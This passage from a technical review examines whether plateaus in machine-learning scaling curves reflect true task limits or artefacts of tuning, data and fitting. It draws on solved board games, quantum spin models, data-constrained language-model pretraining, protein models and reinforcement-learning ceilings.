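Neumann and Gros matched the agents against solvers to check that the plateau was the limit of the game. The largest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo points of a perfect player, which corresponds to an expected score of at least 48.6% against it, where an equal player would score 50%. For Pentago they had to use a nearly perfect opponent, which was their strongest agent with ten times the usual search and a four-terabyte database that restricted it to provably optimal moves in the early and middle game.

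These results suggest that a trend may not show early signs of ending. The following table simplifies them to a straight line that rises 220 points per tenfold increase and stops at perfect play.

| Compute, as a multiple of the amount needed for perfect play | Elo relative to perfect play | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Expected score against a perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −660 | – | 2.2% |
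| 0.01 | −440 | 220 | 7.4% |
| 0.1 | −220 | 220 | 22.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 220 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

The last tenfold increase before the ceiling adds as many rating points as any earlier one. Measured by results against a perfect player, it adds the most, 28 percentage points compared with 15 and 5 for the two before it. The first four scores in the last column lie exactly on a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%, so fitting a sigmoid to them would give a perfect fit but an estimate twice the true ceiling.

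In real data, noise and the gaps between measured agents could hide a slowdown over a small range of compute. A sigmoid, which would include such a slowdown, fits the Hex results equally well. Curves of loss against compute can also behave differently from Elo ratings. A power law with a floor bends gradually. Its slope on logarithmic axes has halved by the time the removable error equals the floor, and careful measurements can detect this change. A slowdown of this kind is useful evidence of a ceiling, but its absence is not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

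Switching to another metric did not help in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros generated positions from random moves, had a solver label the best moves, and measured how well the networks predicted them. The lowest possible loss was 0.336 rather than zero because several moves can be equally good. Agents of every size remained far above this minimum, including the ones that played almost perfectly. Anyone relying on this loss would have concluded that the agents could still improve a lot at the game. The use of random positions may partly explain the high loss. In a follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) sorted positions by how often they come up in play and found that larger agents evaluated them clearly more accurately.

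### Plateaus below the limit

Some curves in the same line of research bent for other reasons. In Oware, a game in which players move seeds between pits, ratings rose with network size and then fell, leaving the largest networks rated well below smaller ones. Neumann and Gros concluded that the training had failed, because a larger network can represent every strategy available to a smaller one. They suspected the cause was how the program encoded the board.

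In the 2024 study, Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, which confirmed that the peak was not perfect play. The study proposed that the peak arose because games of Oware converge on a fairly small set of endings, which makes late positions unusually common in the training data. The larger networks became better at these positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more. Checkers has a similar structure, and its curve turned down too. Comparing large and small networks doesn't require a solver, so researchers can also do it on tasks with an unknown ceiling.

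In physics, Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, found a plateau on a problem where the lowest possible error is zero. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to represent the ground state of a grid of interacting quantum spins, meaning its state of lowest energy. For each arrangement of spins, the network outputs a number that determines the arrangement's probability. The error measure, called the V-score, is

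V-score = number of spins × variance of the energy / (average energy)²

The exact ground state has a single definite energy, so its energy variance and V-score are zero. The V-score fell as a power law in compute on grids of up to 20×20 spins, with networks of two to eight layers. The exponent ranged from 1.29 for the easiest of the four systems to 0.40 for the hardest, in which the interactions between spins conflict.

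The researchers then trained networks of up to 20 layers on one 12×12 system, and the improvement stalled beyond about 12 layers. Going from 12 to 20 layers increases compute by a factor of only about 1.7, but the power law for this system still predicts a drop of roughly a third in the V-score. Because the exact solution has a V-score of zero, the plateau could not be a limit of the task.

Rende and colleagues considered three explanations: the architecture might be unable to represent the state more accurately, the training procedure might fail to find good settings for deep networks, or the training might use too few random samples. Training estimates the energy from sampled spin arrangements, and the main experiments used 16,384 per step. When they repeated the experiment with 20,480, the curve flattened in the same region, so they concluded that sampling was probably not the main cause.

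This evidence is fairly weak, because the number of samples rose by only 25%. The remaining error would have fallen by 20% if it were inversely proportional to the number of samples, and by about 11% if it were inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Variation between training runs could hide changes of this size. A test with four or ten times as many samples would have been stronger, but much more expensive.

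The other two explanations remain open. Rende and colleagues suspect the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, but they did not report a run of the deepest networks with a different one. In a separate experiment on the same system, they changed the architecture by dividing the grid into smaller patches and building in its symmetries. This version reached a V-score that the original design would need about 40 layers to match, according to the power law. So a different design could do better, but the result does not show what limited the original, because the symmetric design may represent the state more accurately or may just be easier to train.

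### Where floors come from in theory

Theory can explain why curves flatten, but it usually doesn't supply the quantities needed to predict when they will. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) divides a typical curve of error against training data into three parts. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With more data, its error falls as a power law. Eventually the curve flattens at an irreducible error, which includes the Bayes error and error from other causes, such as mislabelled examples.

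A coin illustrates the last two parts. Hestness and colleagues prove that if a model estimates the probability of heads by counting, its average error after n flips of a fair coin is about 1/√(2πn), or 4 percentage points after 100 flips and 0.4 after 10,000. More flips keep improving this estimate without making the model any better at predicting individual flips.

Hestness and colleagues trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and reached the irreducible region only in toy problems. The plateaus they saw on real tasks had other causes. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. For translation models of fixed size, a power law with a floor matched the measurements to within 0.6%, but the fit doesn't show what causes the floor,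 which they interpret as the error of a model that has run out of capacity. Some large language models also deviated from the power law, and larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) presents a theory of how a fixed model size or training set limits the loss. If model size stays fixed while the training set grows, the loss approaches the value the same model would reach with unlimited data. If the training set stays fixed while the network becomes wider, the loss approaches that of an infinitely wide network trained on the same data. The theory predicts that the gap to either limit shrinks with an exponent of 1, so a tenfold increase in data or width removes 90% of it. In the width experiments, Bahri and colleagues calculated the infinite-width contribution and subtracted it, and the remaining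 loss closely followed the predicted exponent across several datasets and architectures.

When the other resource is effectively unlimited, progress is slower, and its rate depends on the data. The theory assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways examples can vary. More data or parameters let the network divide this surface into smaller regions. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions. If the network is as accurate as a straight-line approximation within each region, the loss falls with an exponent of about 4/d. With d = 40, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the loss takes 1,024 times as much data. The theory also assumes that the target is a smooth function without noise, so the loss has no floor.

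Bahri and colleagues confirmed the 4/d relation on artificial data produced by another neural network, where they could set d. They describe the relation as less clear on standard image datasets.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) qualifies this account for simpler models. It argues that slow and fast scaling are not separate regimes, because at any moment only one of the two resources is the bottleneck. Adding more of that resource gives slow gains that depend on the data, while adding more of the other gives gains that soon run out. Performance therefore plateaus when the researcher is increasing the one that is not the bottleneck. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), this matters less while developers increase both model size and data, but could matter more if data become scarce.

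Even when the error floor is known, the compute at which it matters depends on the exponent b, which sets how fast the removable error falls as data grows. Suppose the floor is 10% and the removable error at one unit of data is 40%. The removable error then falls to 10% at 4^(1/b) units. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 on real tasks, while the theories they reviewed mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. The removable error would match the floor at about 50 units of data with an exponent of 0.35, and at about 400 million units with an exponent of 0.07.

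In very simple settings, theory can give a better estimate of when more training examples will stop helping. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) derives an error bound for a simplified problem of recovering a signal from noisy data. The bound consists of a floor set by the noise and a learning error that shrinks as the ratio (d + nσ²) / N falls, where d is the dimension of the signal, n the dimension of the space it lies in, σ² the noise variance and N the number of training examples. Someone who knows all these quantities can estimate when the learning error will become small compared with the floor, after which more examples stop helping.

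For real applications, the inputs to such a calculation are mostly unknown. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) had to estimate irreducible error from expert opinion and earlier studies. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) includes an irreducible error in its equation because any suitable equation must have one, but does not derive its value. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) considers it unclear how the theoretical models apply to large language models at all.

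### Using known limits to test detection methods

Researchers can use tasks with known limits to measure how often a detection method is wrong. For example, they could remove from the Connect Four results every agent trained with more than a tenth of the compute needed for perfect play, then use a fitting method to estimate a 95% interval for the ceiling. Repeating this across games, board sizes and cut-off points would show how often the interval contains the true value. The published fits do not test this, because Jones fixed the ceiling in advance and Neumann and Gros fitted straight lines to the agents below it.

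The other cases can be used to test a method for false alarms. A method that treats every flat or falling stretch as the limit of the task would be right about Connect Four and wrong about Oware, the small speech models and the quantum spins. A better method would also involve testing larger models or different training settings before reaching a conclusion.

Results from these tasks transfer only partly to open-ended ones such as writing software or giving medical advice. Scaling differs even among board games. Neumann and Gros calculated that playing strength grew with an exponent of about 1.3 in Hex and 0.55 in the games from their own study, and they could not explain the difference. AlphaZero also generates its own training data and receives an exact result from every game. An open-ended test combines many skills, each of which may have its own limit, and its scoring may be unreliable.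 A method that finds the ceiling in Connect Four may therefore still fail on a medical test, though one that fails even in Connect Four deserves little trust there.

When the best possible score on a task is unknown, human performance can partly substitute for it. Hestness and colleagues suggest that the best human error rate, measured with the same information that the model receives, is an upper bound on the irreducible error. If a model levels off at 12% error and specialists have a 5% error rate, at least 7 percentage points of the model's error are removable. Once the model outperforms the specialists, the comparison cannot show how much further its error could fall.

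## Pretraining experiments that change what is held fixed

Even when nobody knows the best possible score, researchers can learn what causes a plateau by changing something they had held fixed. They train a series of models with increasing compute until scores stop improving, then change one resource or setting, train a new series, and evaluate it on the same test. If the new series scores higher, the task itself did not cause the plateau. If it doesn't, this intervention test still cannot prove that the task is the limit, because an untried change might raise scores.

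A new recipe can improve the score at one budget without moving the ceiling. In the power law with a floor, it might lower only the constant a, so it reaches the same losses with less compute but ends at the same floor. It might instead raise the exponent b or lower the floor. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to test several budgets and retune the other settings after each change, since the old values may worsen the new series' results.

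### Fixed data and unlimited compute

Data is a natural first choice of resource to hold fixed, because developers' compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold per year and web text grows 3%. They limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text and spent extra compute on larger models and on more epochs (passes through the same text).

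With the usual settings, training for more epochs and using larger models both eventually made results worse. A 300-million-parameter model began to lose accuracy on new text after too many epochs, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The models were overfitting, which means they learned peculiarities of their training text that do not carry over to other text. The best loss was 3.75.

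Kim and colleagues then tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weight decay separately for each model size. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, which discourages memorisation. The larger models needed a value of 3.2, about 30 times the customary 0.1. Loss now fell steadily with model size and fitted

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Since compute was not the constraint, the team compared recipes by the floor of such fits instead of by their loss at one budget. They also tried ensembles, which average the outputs of several models trained on the same text with different random seeds.

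| Recipe with 200 million tokens | Best loss | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 3.75 | Measured |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| The same, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

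The estimate of 3.43 comes from fitting an equation with three constants to results from four model sizes. Repeating the work with three seeds changed the estimate by at most 0.02, but that does not test the equation. The trained models provide firmer evidence that 3.43 was a limit of the recipe and not of the data. An ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models achieved a loss below 3.43. A single model of that size reached 3.36 after training on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an eight-model ensemble, which had seen only the same 200 million tokens.

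The team repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted each recipe's best loss against the amount of data. The fitted curves level off between 1.89 and 1.96, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. The recipes differ by as much as 0.58 at 200 million tokens but would differ by at most 0.07 with unlimited data. The table lists each recipe's limit for a particular amount of text, and the values near 1.9 estimate the loss that would remain if text were unlimited too. If every recipe eventually learns everything learnable, that remaining loss is due to the randomness of the text.

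On this reading, the better recipes need less data but don't change the final floor. With a floor of 1.9, the removable loss is 1.85 under the usual recipe and 1.27 under the best one. At an exponent of 0.235, the usual recipe would need about five times as much text to match the best one through data alone. Kim and colleagues report a factor of 5.17, or 3.75 for the best ensemble they actually trained.

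### How much the floor depends on the equation

The values near 1.9 are much less certain than the differences between recipes. Each comes from fitting three constants to results at four data budgets, and for the best recipe all four points are extrapolated from other extrapolations. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, show how much the estimate can change. They trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, with strong weight decay, and fitted several equations to the 20 results. They also fitted the equations to Kim and colleagues' runs with strong weight decay.

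| Equation | Floor, all 20 runs | Floor without the 400-million-token runs | Floor, runs of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 2.11 | 1.63 | 2.66 |
| Quanta law | 0.23 | 0.00 | 2.32 |
| SoftQ law | 0.31 | 0.00 | 2.44 |

The Chinchilla law has separate terms for model size and data, so it implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In these experiments larger models benefited more. The SoftQ law, which Xu and colleagues propose, allows for this by combining the two terms before raising them to a power:

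loss = E + (A × N^(−ρ) + B × U^(−ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of unique tokens, E is the floor, and ρ sets how sharply the bottleneck shifts from model size to data. The Quanta law is the case where ρ = 1.

Xu and colleagues fitted the laws to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the runs with 400 million. The SoftQ law had a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. But the same fit put SoftQ's floor at practically zero, which would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. Adding five more runs raised the floor to 0.31, and the same law gives 2.44 on the other team's runs. So an equation can apparently predict nearby results very well and still be almost useless for estimating the floor.

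The same study also found that models trained with strong weight decay could learn more from the same data if they trained simultaneously on the ordinary text and on copies with some tokens hidden. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million training tokens, this lowered the average loss over five seeds from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that at 200 to 400 million tokens, adding the copies improves the model as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

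### What repetition costs

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the plateau under repetition as the sum of two opposing effects. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law. Its simplest version is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / (U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

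where R is the number of epochs after the first. The third term treats repeated tokens as if they were new, so it keeps falling as R grows, but more and more slowly. The penalty at the end grows by the same amount with each epoch. It also doubles when the model doubles in size or the unique text halves. Loss is lowest where the two effects balance, which a short calculation puts at

1 + R = (βB × U^(1−β) / (P × N))^(1/(1+β))

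Around this number of epochs the curve is flat, and beyond it the loss rises.

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the overfitting coefficient P by roughly 70%. If β is one third and nothing else changes, this raises the best number of epochs by a factor of about 2.5. But other constants also change. In single-epoch training, strong weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. Under the fitted law, strong weight decay would become better above about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP with 250 million unique tokens.

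To check, Lovelace and colleagues used a more flexible version of their law to choose the model size and number of epochs for each setting, then trained those models. The losses below are the natural logarithms of their published perplexities.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, weight decay 0.1 | Loss, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| 1 × 10^19 | 3.14 | 3.01 |

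A team that used only the customary weight decay would see a plateau here. Changing that one setting removes the plateau on the same data and over the same range of compute. However, part of the flatness may come from a poor recommendation, since the last model in the middle column has 3 billion parameters, three times as many as the largest model used to fit the law.

Lovelace and colleagues also traced an apparent ceiling in earlier work to poorly fitting constants. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues published a law in which enlarging a model beyond the size that suits its data brings less and less benefit. With their constants, the model's effective size could never exceed about six times the suitable size. But they had taken the underlying Chinchilla constants from another team's runs, and those constants explained only 71% of the variance in the Muennighoff team's single-epoch results.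 Refitting raised this to 99% and moved the limit to about 3,300 times the suitable size, which is practically no limit.

### Starting from an overtrained model

A pretraining run can also start from an existing model, and this starting point is another thing that researchers can change. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained models in two stages, in more than 450 runs with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. In the second stage they either continued training on code or mathematics, or enlarged the model, for example by copying its layers, and trained it on more of the same text. Their equation for the final loss is

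loss = E + A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁)

with D₁ tokens in the first stage and D₂ in the second. More first-stage training gives the second stage a better start, through the factor D₁^(−α₁). It also lowers the exponent for the second stage, α₂ − α₃ log D₁, so each further token helps less. For models enlarged by copying layers, leaving out the interaction between the stages raised the typical prediction error from 0.003 to 0.008.

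"Saturates" in the title refers to this smaller exponent. The equation has the same floor E for every value of D₁, so it describes slower progress towards the same limit. But slower progress can look like a ceiling in practice. When Liew and Kato enlarged models from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, the gains shrank until a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch overtook the enlarged ones. This happened even though the comparison favoured the enlarged models by counting only their second-stage tokens.

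The equation also predicts that first-stage training can eventually become harmful. Differentiating it with respect to log D₁ shows that the benefit of first-stage training vanishes when log D₂ = α₁/α₃. Beyond that point, more first-stage training should make the final model worse. Liew and Kato looked for this reversal by training a small enlarged model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but did not confirm it because differences between random seeds were as large as the expected effect. A larger model did not show the reversal either. Liew and Kato also expect the equation to fail for extremely large D₁, where its exponent would reach zero and then change sign.

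### How poor tuning bends a curve

Scaling experiments can also go wrong when the settings suit some model sizes better than others. The best-known disagreement about scaling largely arose this way. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as compute^0.88, while Hoffmann and colleagues, in the Chinchilla study, put the exponent at about 0.5. With 100 times more compute, the best model would be 58 times larger and trained on 1.7 times as much text under the first rule, but ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text under the second.

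*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) approximately reproduced the 2020 setup and corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs. The results below are for one of two text collections.

| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
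| Also shortening the learning-rate warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and an optimiser setting for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The 2020 study left the last layer out of its compute count, though that layer accounts for about 10% of the total in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. It also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens, and many small models reached their best use of compute before this warm-up ended. Its batches were so large that small models took only a few hundred training steps. The learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, made little difference to the exponent.

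A shorter warm-up and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets and by very little at large ones. Poor tuning at either end of the budget range can create a false floor. Suppose the true losses at three budgets, equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, are 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24, which follow a power law with no floor. If poor tuning adds 0.20 to the smallest run's loss, the three-point formula gives a floor of 2.7 rather than zero. Adding 0.05 to the largest run's loss instead gives a floor of 2.2. The poorly tuned runs were the small ones in the 2020 setup and the large ones when Kim and colleagues used the usual weight decay.

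In Porian and colleagues' experiments, only the fully tuned runs followed a power law with a floor that extrapolated well. A further run with about 8 × 10^19 FLOP fell on the predicted curve, with a loss of 2.943. They suggest that a predictable trend indicates good tuning, but it is not a reliable indicator. The 2020 setup produced almost the same curve of loss against compute as the final one, even though the two lead to very different recommendations for model size. The curves matched because the 2020 setup's excess loss and undercounted compute happened to cancel.

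### When the target is not the pretraining loss

The experiments so far mostly measured loss on text similar to the training text. Developers often want something else from a model, and progress on that can stop while the loss still falls. Protein language models, which learn to predict the amino acids in protein sequences, are a useful case because laboratory experiments provide an independent measure of performance. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) takes the optimistic view that their loss follows a power law, that they still look undertrained, and that further scaling should substantially improve them.

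Researchers often test how well a model predicts the effect of mutations on a protein's function. The model ranks mutants by the probability it assigns to their sequences, and researchers compare this ranking with measurements from the ProteinGym benchmark. They use the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest sign that loss can improve with little gain in score. It compares the existing ESM-2 models with new models of the same design that were trained for 150,000 steps instead of 500,000. At 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the new models had a higher loss, but at every size their average correlation over 217 ProteinGym experiments was at most 0.016 lower. The extra training seems to have improved the loss without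 adding much to the score, though the comparison does not isolate training length because different teams trained the two sets of models in separate runs.

Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, varied the data instead, testing 14 models from the AMPLIFY family, each trained on the protein sequences available in a different year from 2011 to 2024. The correlation rose and fell, peaking at 0.38, and declined between 2018 and 2021 while the database gained a billion sequences. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not saturated, since their scores still respond to changes in the data. That inference is weak because each model came from a single training run, and a plateau with random variation between runs would look much the same. The study also reports no pretraining loss, so it cannot show that loss kept improving.

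There are several possible explanations for the uneven scores. Noisy laboratory measurements could limit any model's correlation, but they do not explain a peak of 0.38, because Spinner and colleagues got higher correlations on the same benchmark. They fitted a simple statistical model to AMPLIFY's internal representations and some of the measurements, then tested it on the rest. The correlation was 0.52 when they used 10% of the measurements for fitting and about 0.675 when they used 80%.

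These gains may suggest that models need measurements of function more than they need additional sequences. But part of the improvement arose because the random split put mutations at the same position in both the training and the test data. Under that split, a basic encoding of the mutations beat AMPLIFY's representations until the training share was large. When positions were kept separate, the basic encoding's score fell to almost zero, while AMPLIFY's results still improved with more measurements. *ProTEUS* (2026) also found that more functional data helped, raising the correlation on its own test from 0.842 to 0.933. It trained on such measurements directly, so its scores are not comparable with AMPLIFY's 0.38.

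The mix of sequences probably also matters. The database grew partly by adding near-copies of known proteins. Proteins with many known relatives tended to benefit from later data, while those with few showed weak or declining trends. For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6. *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model* (2025) reports that AMPLIFY matches ESM-2 at almost half the size and attributes this to training data that preserve the natural distribution of proteins, but the two model families also differ in other ways.

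These experiments give little support for a general limit on useful model size. *ProtLingo* (2026) compared several protein models under the same conditions, and the larger conventional ones generally still scored highest. A stronger test would train models of several sizes on each of several datasets, repeat the runs, and report both loss and ProteinGym scores.

### From small experiments to frontier models

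All the language-model experiments in this section are small. The largest models trained by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues had 1.4 billion parameters. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm their exponents at frontier scale. The largest run by Porian and colleagues used about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/7,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

Some of these effects may shrink with scale, while others may grow. Porian and colleagues expect the problems they found to fade in larger runs, because the last layer becomes a negligible part of the compute and a fixed warm-up becomes short relative to the run. Overfitting could become more important if compute continues to grow faster than the supply of text. A small experiment may therefore exaggerate the benefit of better tuning and understate the benefit of more data.

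The fivefold data saving that Kim and colleagues found shows how hard such results are to project. Their fitted curves imply that the saving would persist at larger data budgets. If the usual recipe and the best one shared a loss floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.235, the best recipe's loss would be about 0.07 lower at 2 trillion tokens, 10,000 times their smallest budget. But the floors they estimated for their recipes also span 0.07, and a difference in floors of that size could double the advantage or eliminate it.

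## Reinforcement learning experiments

The same intervention test works for reinforcement learning. In one of the few direct checks of a fitted ceiling, researchers fitted a curve to the first half of a long reinforcement learning run and compared the curve with the second half.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems starts from a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics problems with known results. The model writes several answers to each problem, often 16, and the program gives each answer a reward, for example +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used method, computes a value for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct answer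 gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in answers with positive values more likely and the tokens in answers with negative values less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### ScaleRL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They call their final recipe ScaleRL. Most runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held out 1,000 of these problems at random and trained on the rest, repeating them as compute grew. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times, and the share of correct answers is the pass rate. Because every measurement used the same 1,000 problems, their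 selection could move the whole curve up or down but could not make it jagged. Random variation in the 16,000 sampled answers gives each pass rate a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points.

The team fitted the sigmoid introduced earlier, measuring compute in GPU-hours. A is the ceiling for a fixed model and fixed training data, C_mid is the midpoint, where the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness. Two recipes with the same A but different B or C_mid end at the same score, but one gets there sooner.

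For runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 8,000 and compared it with the rest. For the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted it to the first 50,000. That fit gave a ceiling of A = 0.645, with B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909, and measurements from the second half closely followed the predicted curve. A fit to the entire run gave a ceiling of 0.655.

The prediction succeeded, but the test was easier than the size of the run suggests. According to the fitted constants, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% at 100,000. Even with a starting pass rate of zero, the predicted rise over the second half would have been only 3 points. A forecast of no further change would have been nearly as accurate. The result does rule out a collapse or a second steep rise in that range, and some other recipes did collapse.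 A fit to the first 10,000 GPU-hours, when the model had made less than half of its gain, would have been a much harder test of the ceiling.

### The sigmoid and the power law on the same run

Pretraining researchers would normally fit a power law with a limit. On the 100,000-GPU-hour run, Khatri and colleagues found that the power law's estimated ceiling depended heavily on where the fit began. The estimate was 1.0, a perfect score, when the fit began at 1,500 GPU-hours, and 0.74 when it began at 5,000. A sigmoid fit gave 0.645 from both starting points.

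The table below shows why. It gives the model's progress at the start, logarithmic midpoint and end of each range if the true curve were exactly the fitted sigmoid. The fourth column applies the three-point formula used earlier for error floors.

| Range fitted (GPU-hours) | Share of eventual gain at the three points | Gain in each half of the range | Ceiling implied by a power law, relative to the true gain | Ceiling reported for the real data |
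|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 3%, 40%, 93% | 37, then 53 points | None | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 21%, 65%, 93% | 44, then 28 points | 1.40 times | 0.74 |
| 30,000 to 60,000 | 85%, 91%, 95% | 6, then 4 points | 1.01 times | About 0.65 |

A power law with a ceiling always gains less in the second half of such a range than in the first. In the top row, the second half's gain is larger, so no power law of this kind passes through all three points, and a fitting program will set the ceiling as high as it can. Once compute is well above C_mid, the two equations have nearly the same shape, so fitting the power law to the last range gives the right value. By then the curve is almost flat, and little further gain remains to be predicted.

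The comparison favours the sigmoid, but it wasn't entirely fair. Khatri and colleagues searched for the sigmoid's ceiling only between 0.45 and 0.80, so the fit could not have returned a ceiling of 1.0. This restriction probably didn't affect the result on this run, because the best value was well inside the range. They also judged the power law by its ceiling rather than by its prediction for the pass rate at 100,000 GPU-hours, which they could measure.

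### Ceilings that move with the recipe

The clearest single change was computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 on one baseline recipe. In these experiments, one group of GPUs generates the answers and another updates the model, and their software computes slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training scales each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, so small mismatches distort what the model learns. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer reduces these mismatches.

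Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised the baseline's ceiling substantially. Discarding problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time did too. Under DAPO, a popular loss function, even the limit on the size of each update affected the ceiling, which rose and then fell as the limit increased.

These early estimates rest on little data. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers hit the length limit. The fits leave out the first 1,500 hours, so only about 13 measurements remain. The baseline's ceiling of 0.52 is therefore a prediction, and the run would have broken down before reaching it.

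Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings all agreed to within 0.02. Removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt a larger one, Llama 4 Scout. Returning to the DAPO loss left the ceiling about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, which slowed progress. Several of the components probably prevent the same instability, so the others can compensate when one is missing. The effect of the precision fix depends on the rest of the recipe, so it does not necessarily raise the ceiling by nine points in other recipes.

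Some changes still raised the ceiling after that.

| ScaleRL run | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, 768 answers per step | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 512 answers per step | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 answers per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Output limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

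Larger batches and longer outputs raise the performance ceiling but slow early progress. For any starting pass rate between 0 and 0.3, the fitted curves for batches of 768 and 2,048 answers per step cross somewhere between 38,000 and 57,000 GPU-hours. A team that compared them at 16,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the smaller batch, and might later have mistaken its plateau for the model's limit. The advantage of Scout, the larger model, appeared sooner. It passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

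The number of answers per problem mattered less. With the total batch fixed, runs with 8, 24 and 32 answers had ceilings between 0.585 and 0.595, slightly below the 0.610 for the standard 16. The range of 8 to 32 answers is much narrower than the increase from 16 to 512 in *BroRL*, so the results don't conflict.

To find out how much of such a difference could be chance, Khatri and colleagues repeated the standard run three times. The fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted a margin of error of 0.02. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and the margin comes from one stable recipe at one scale. The large-batch run itself levelled off near 0.65, above any plausible ceiling for the standard recipe. If the gap of 0.035 between the two batch sizes rested on extrapolation alone, it would be unconvincing, since each ceiling could be off by 0.02.

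### Where the forecasts are weak

Most of the checks extrapolate by a factor of two. The longest extrapolation, for Scout, was from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, a factor of 2.8. Developers planning a run ten times larger than any before it have no comparable evidence.

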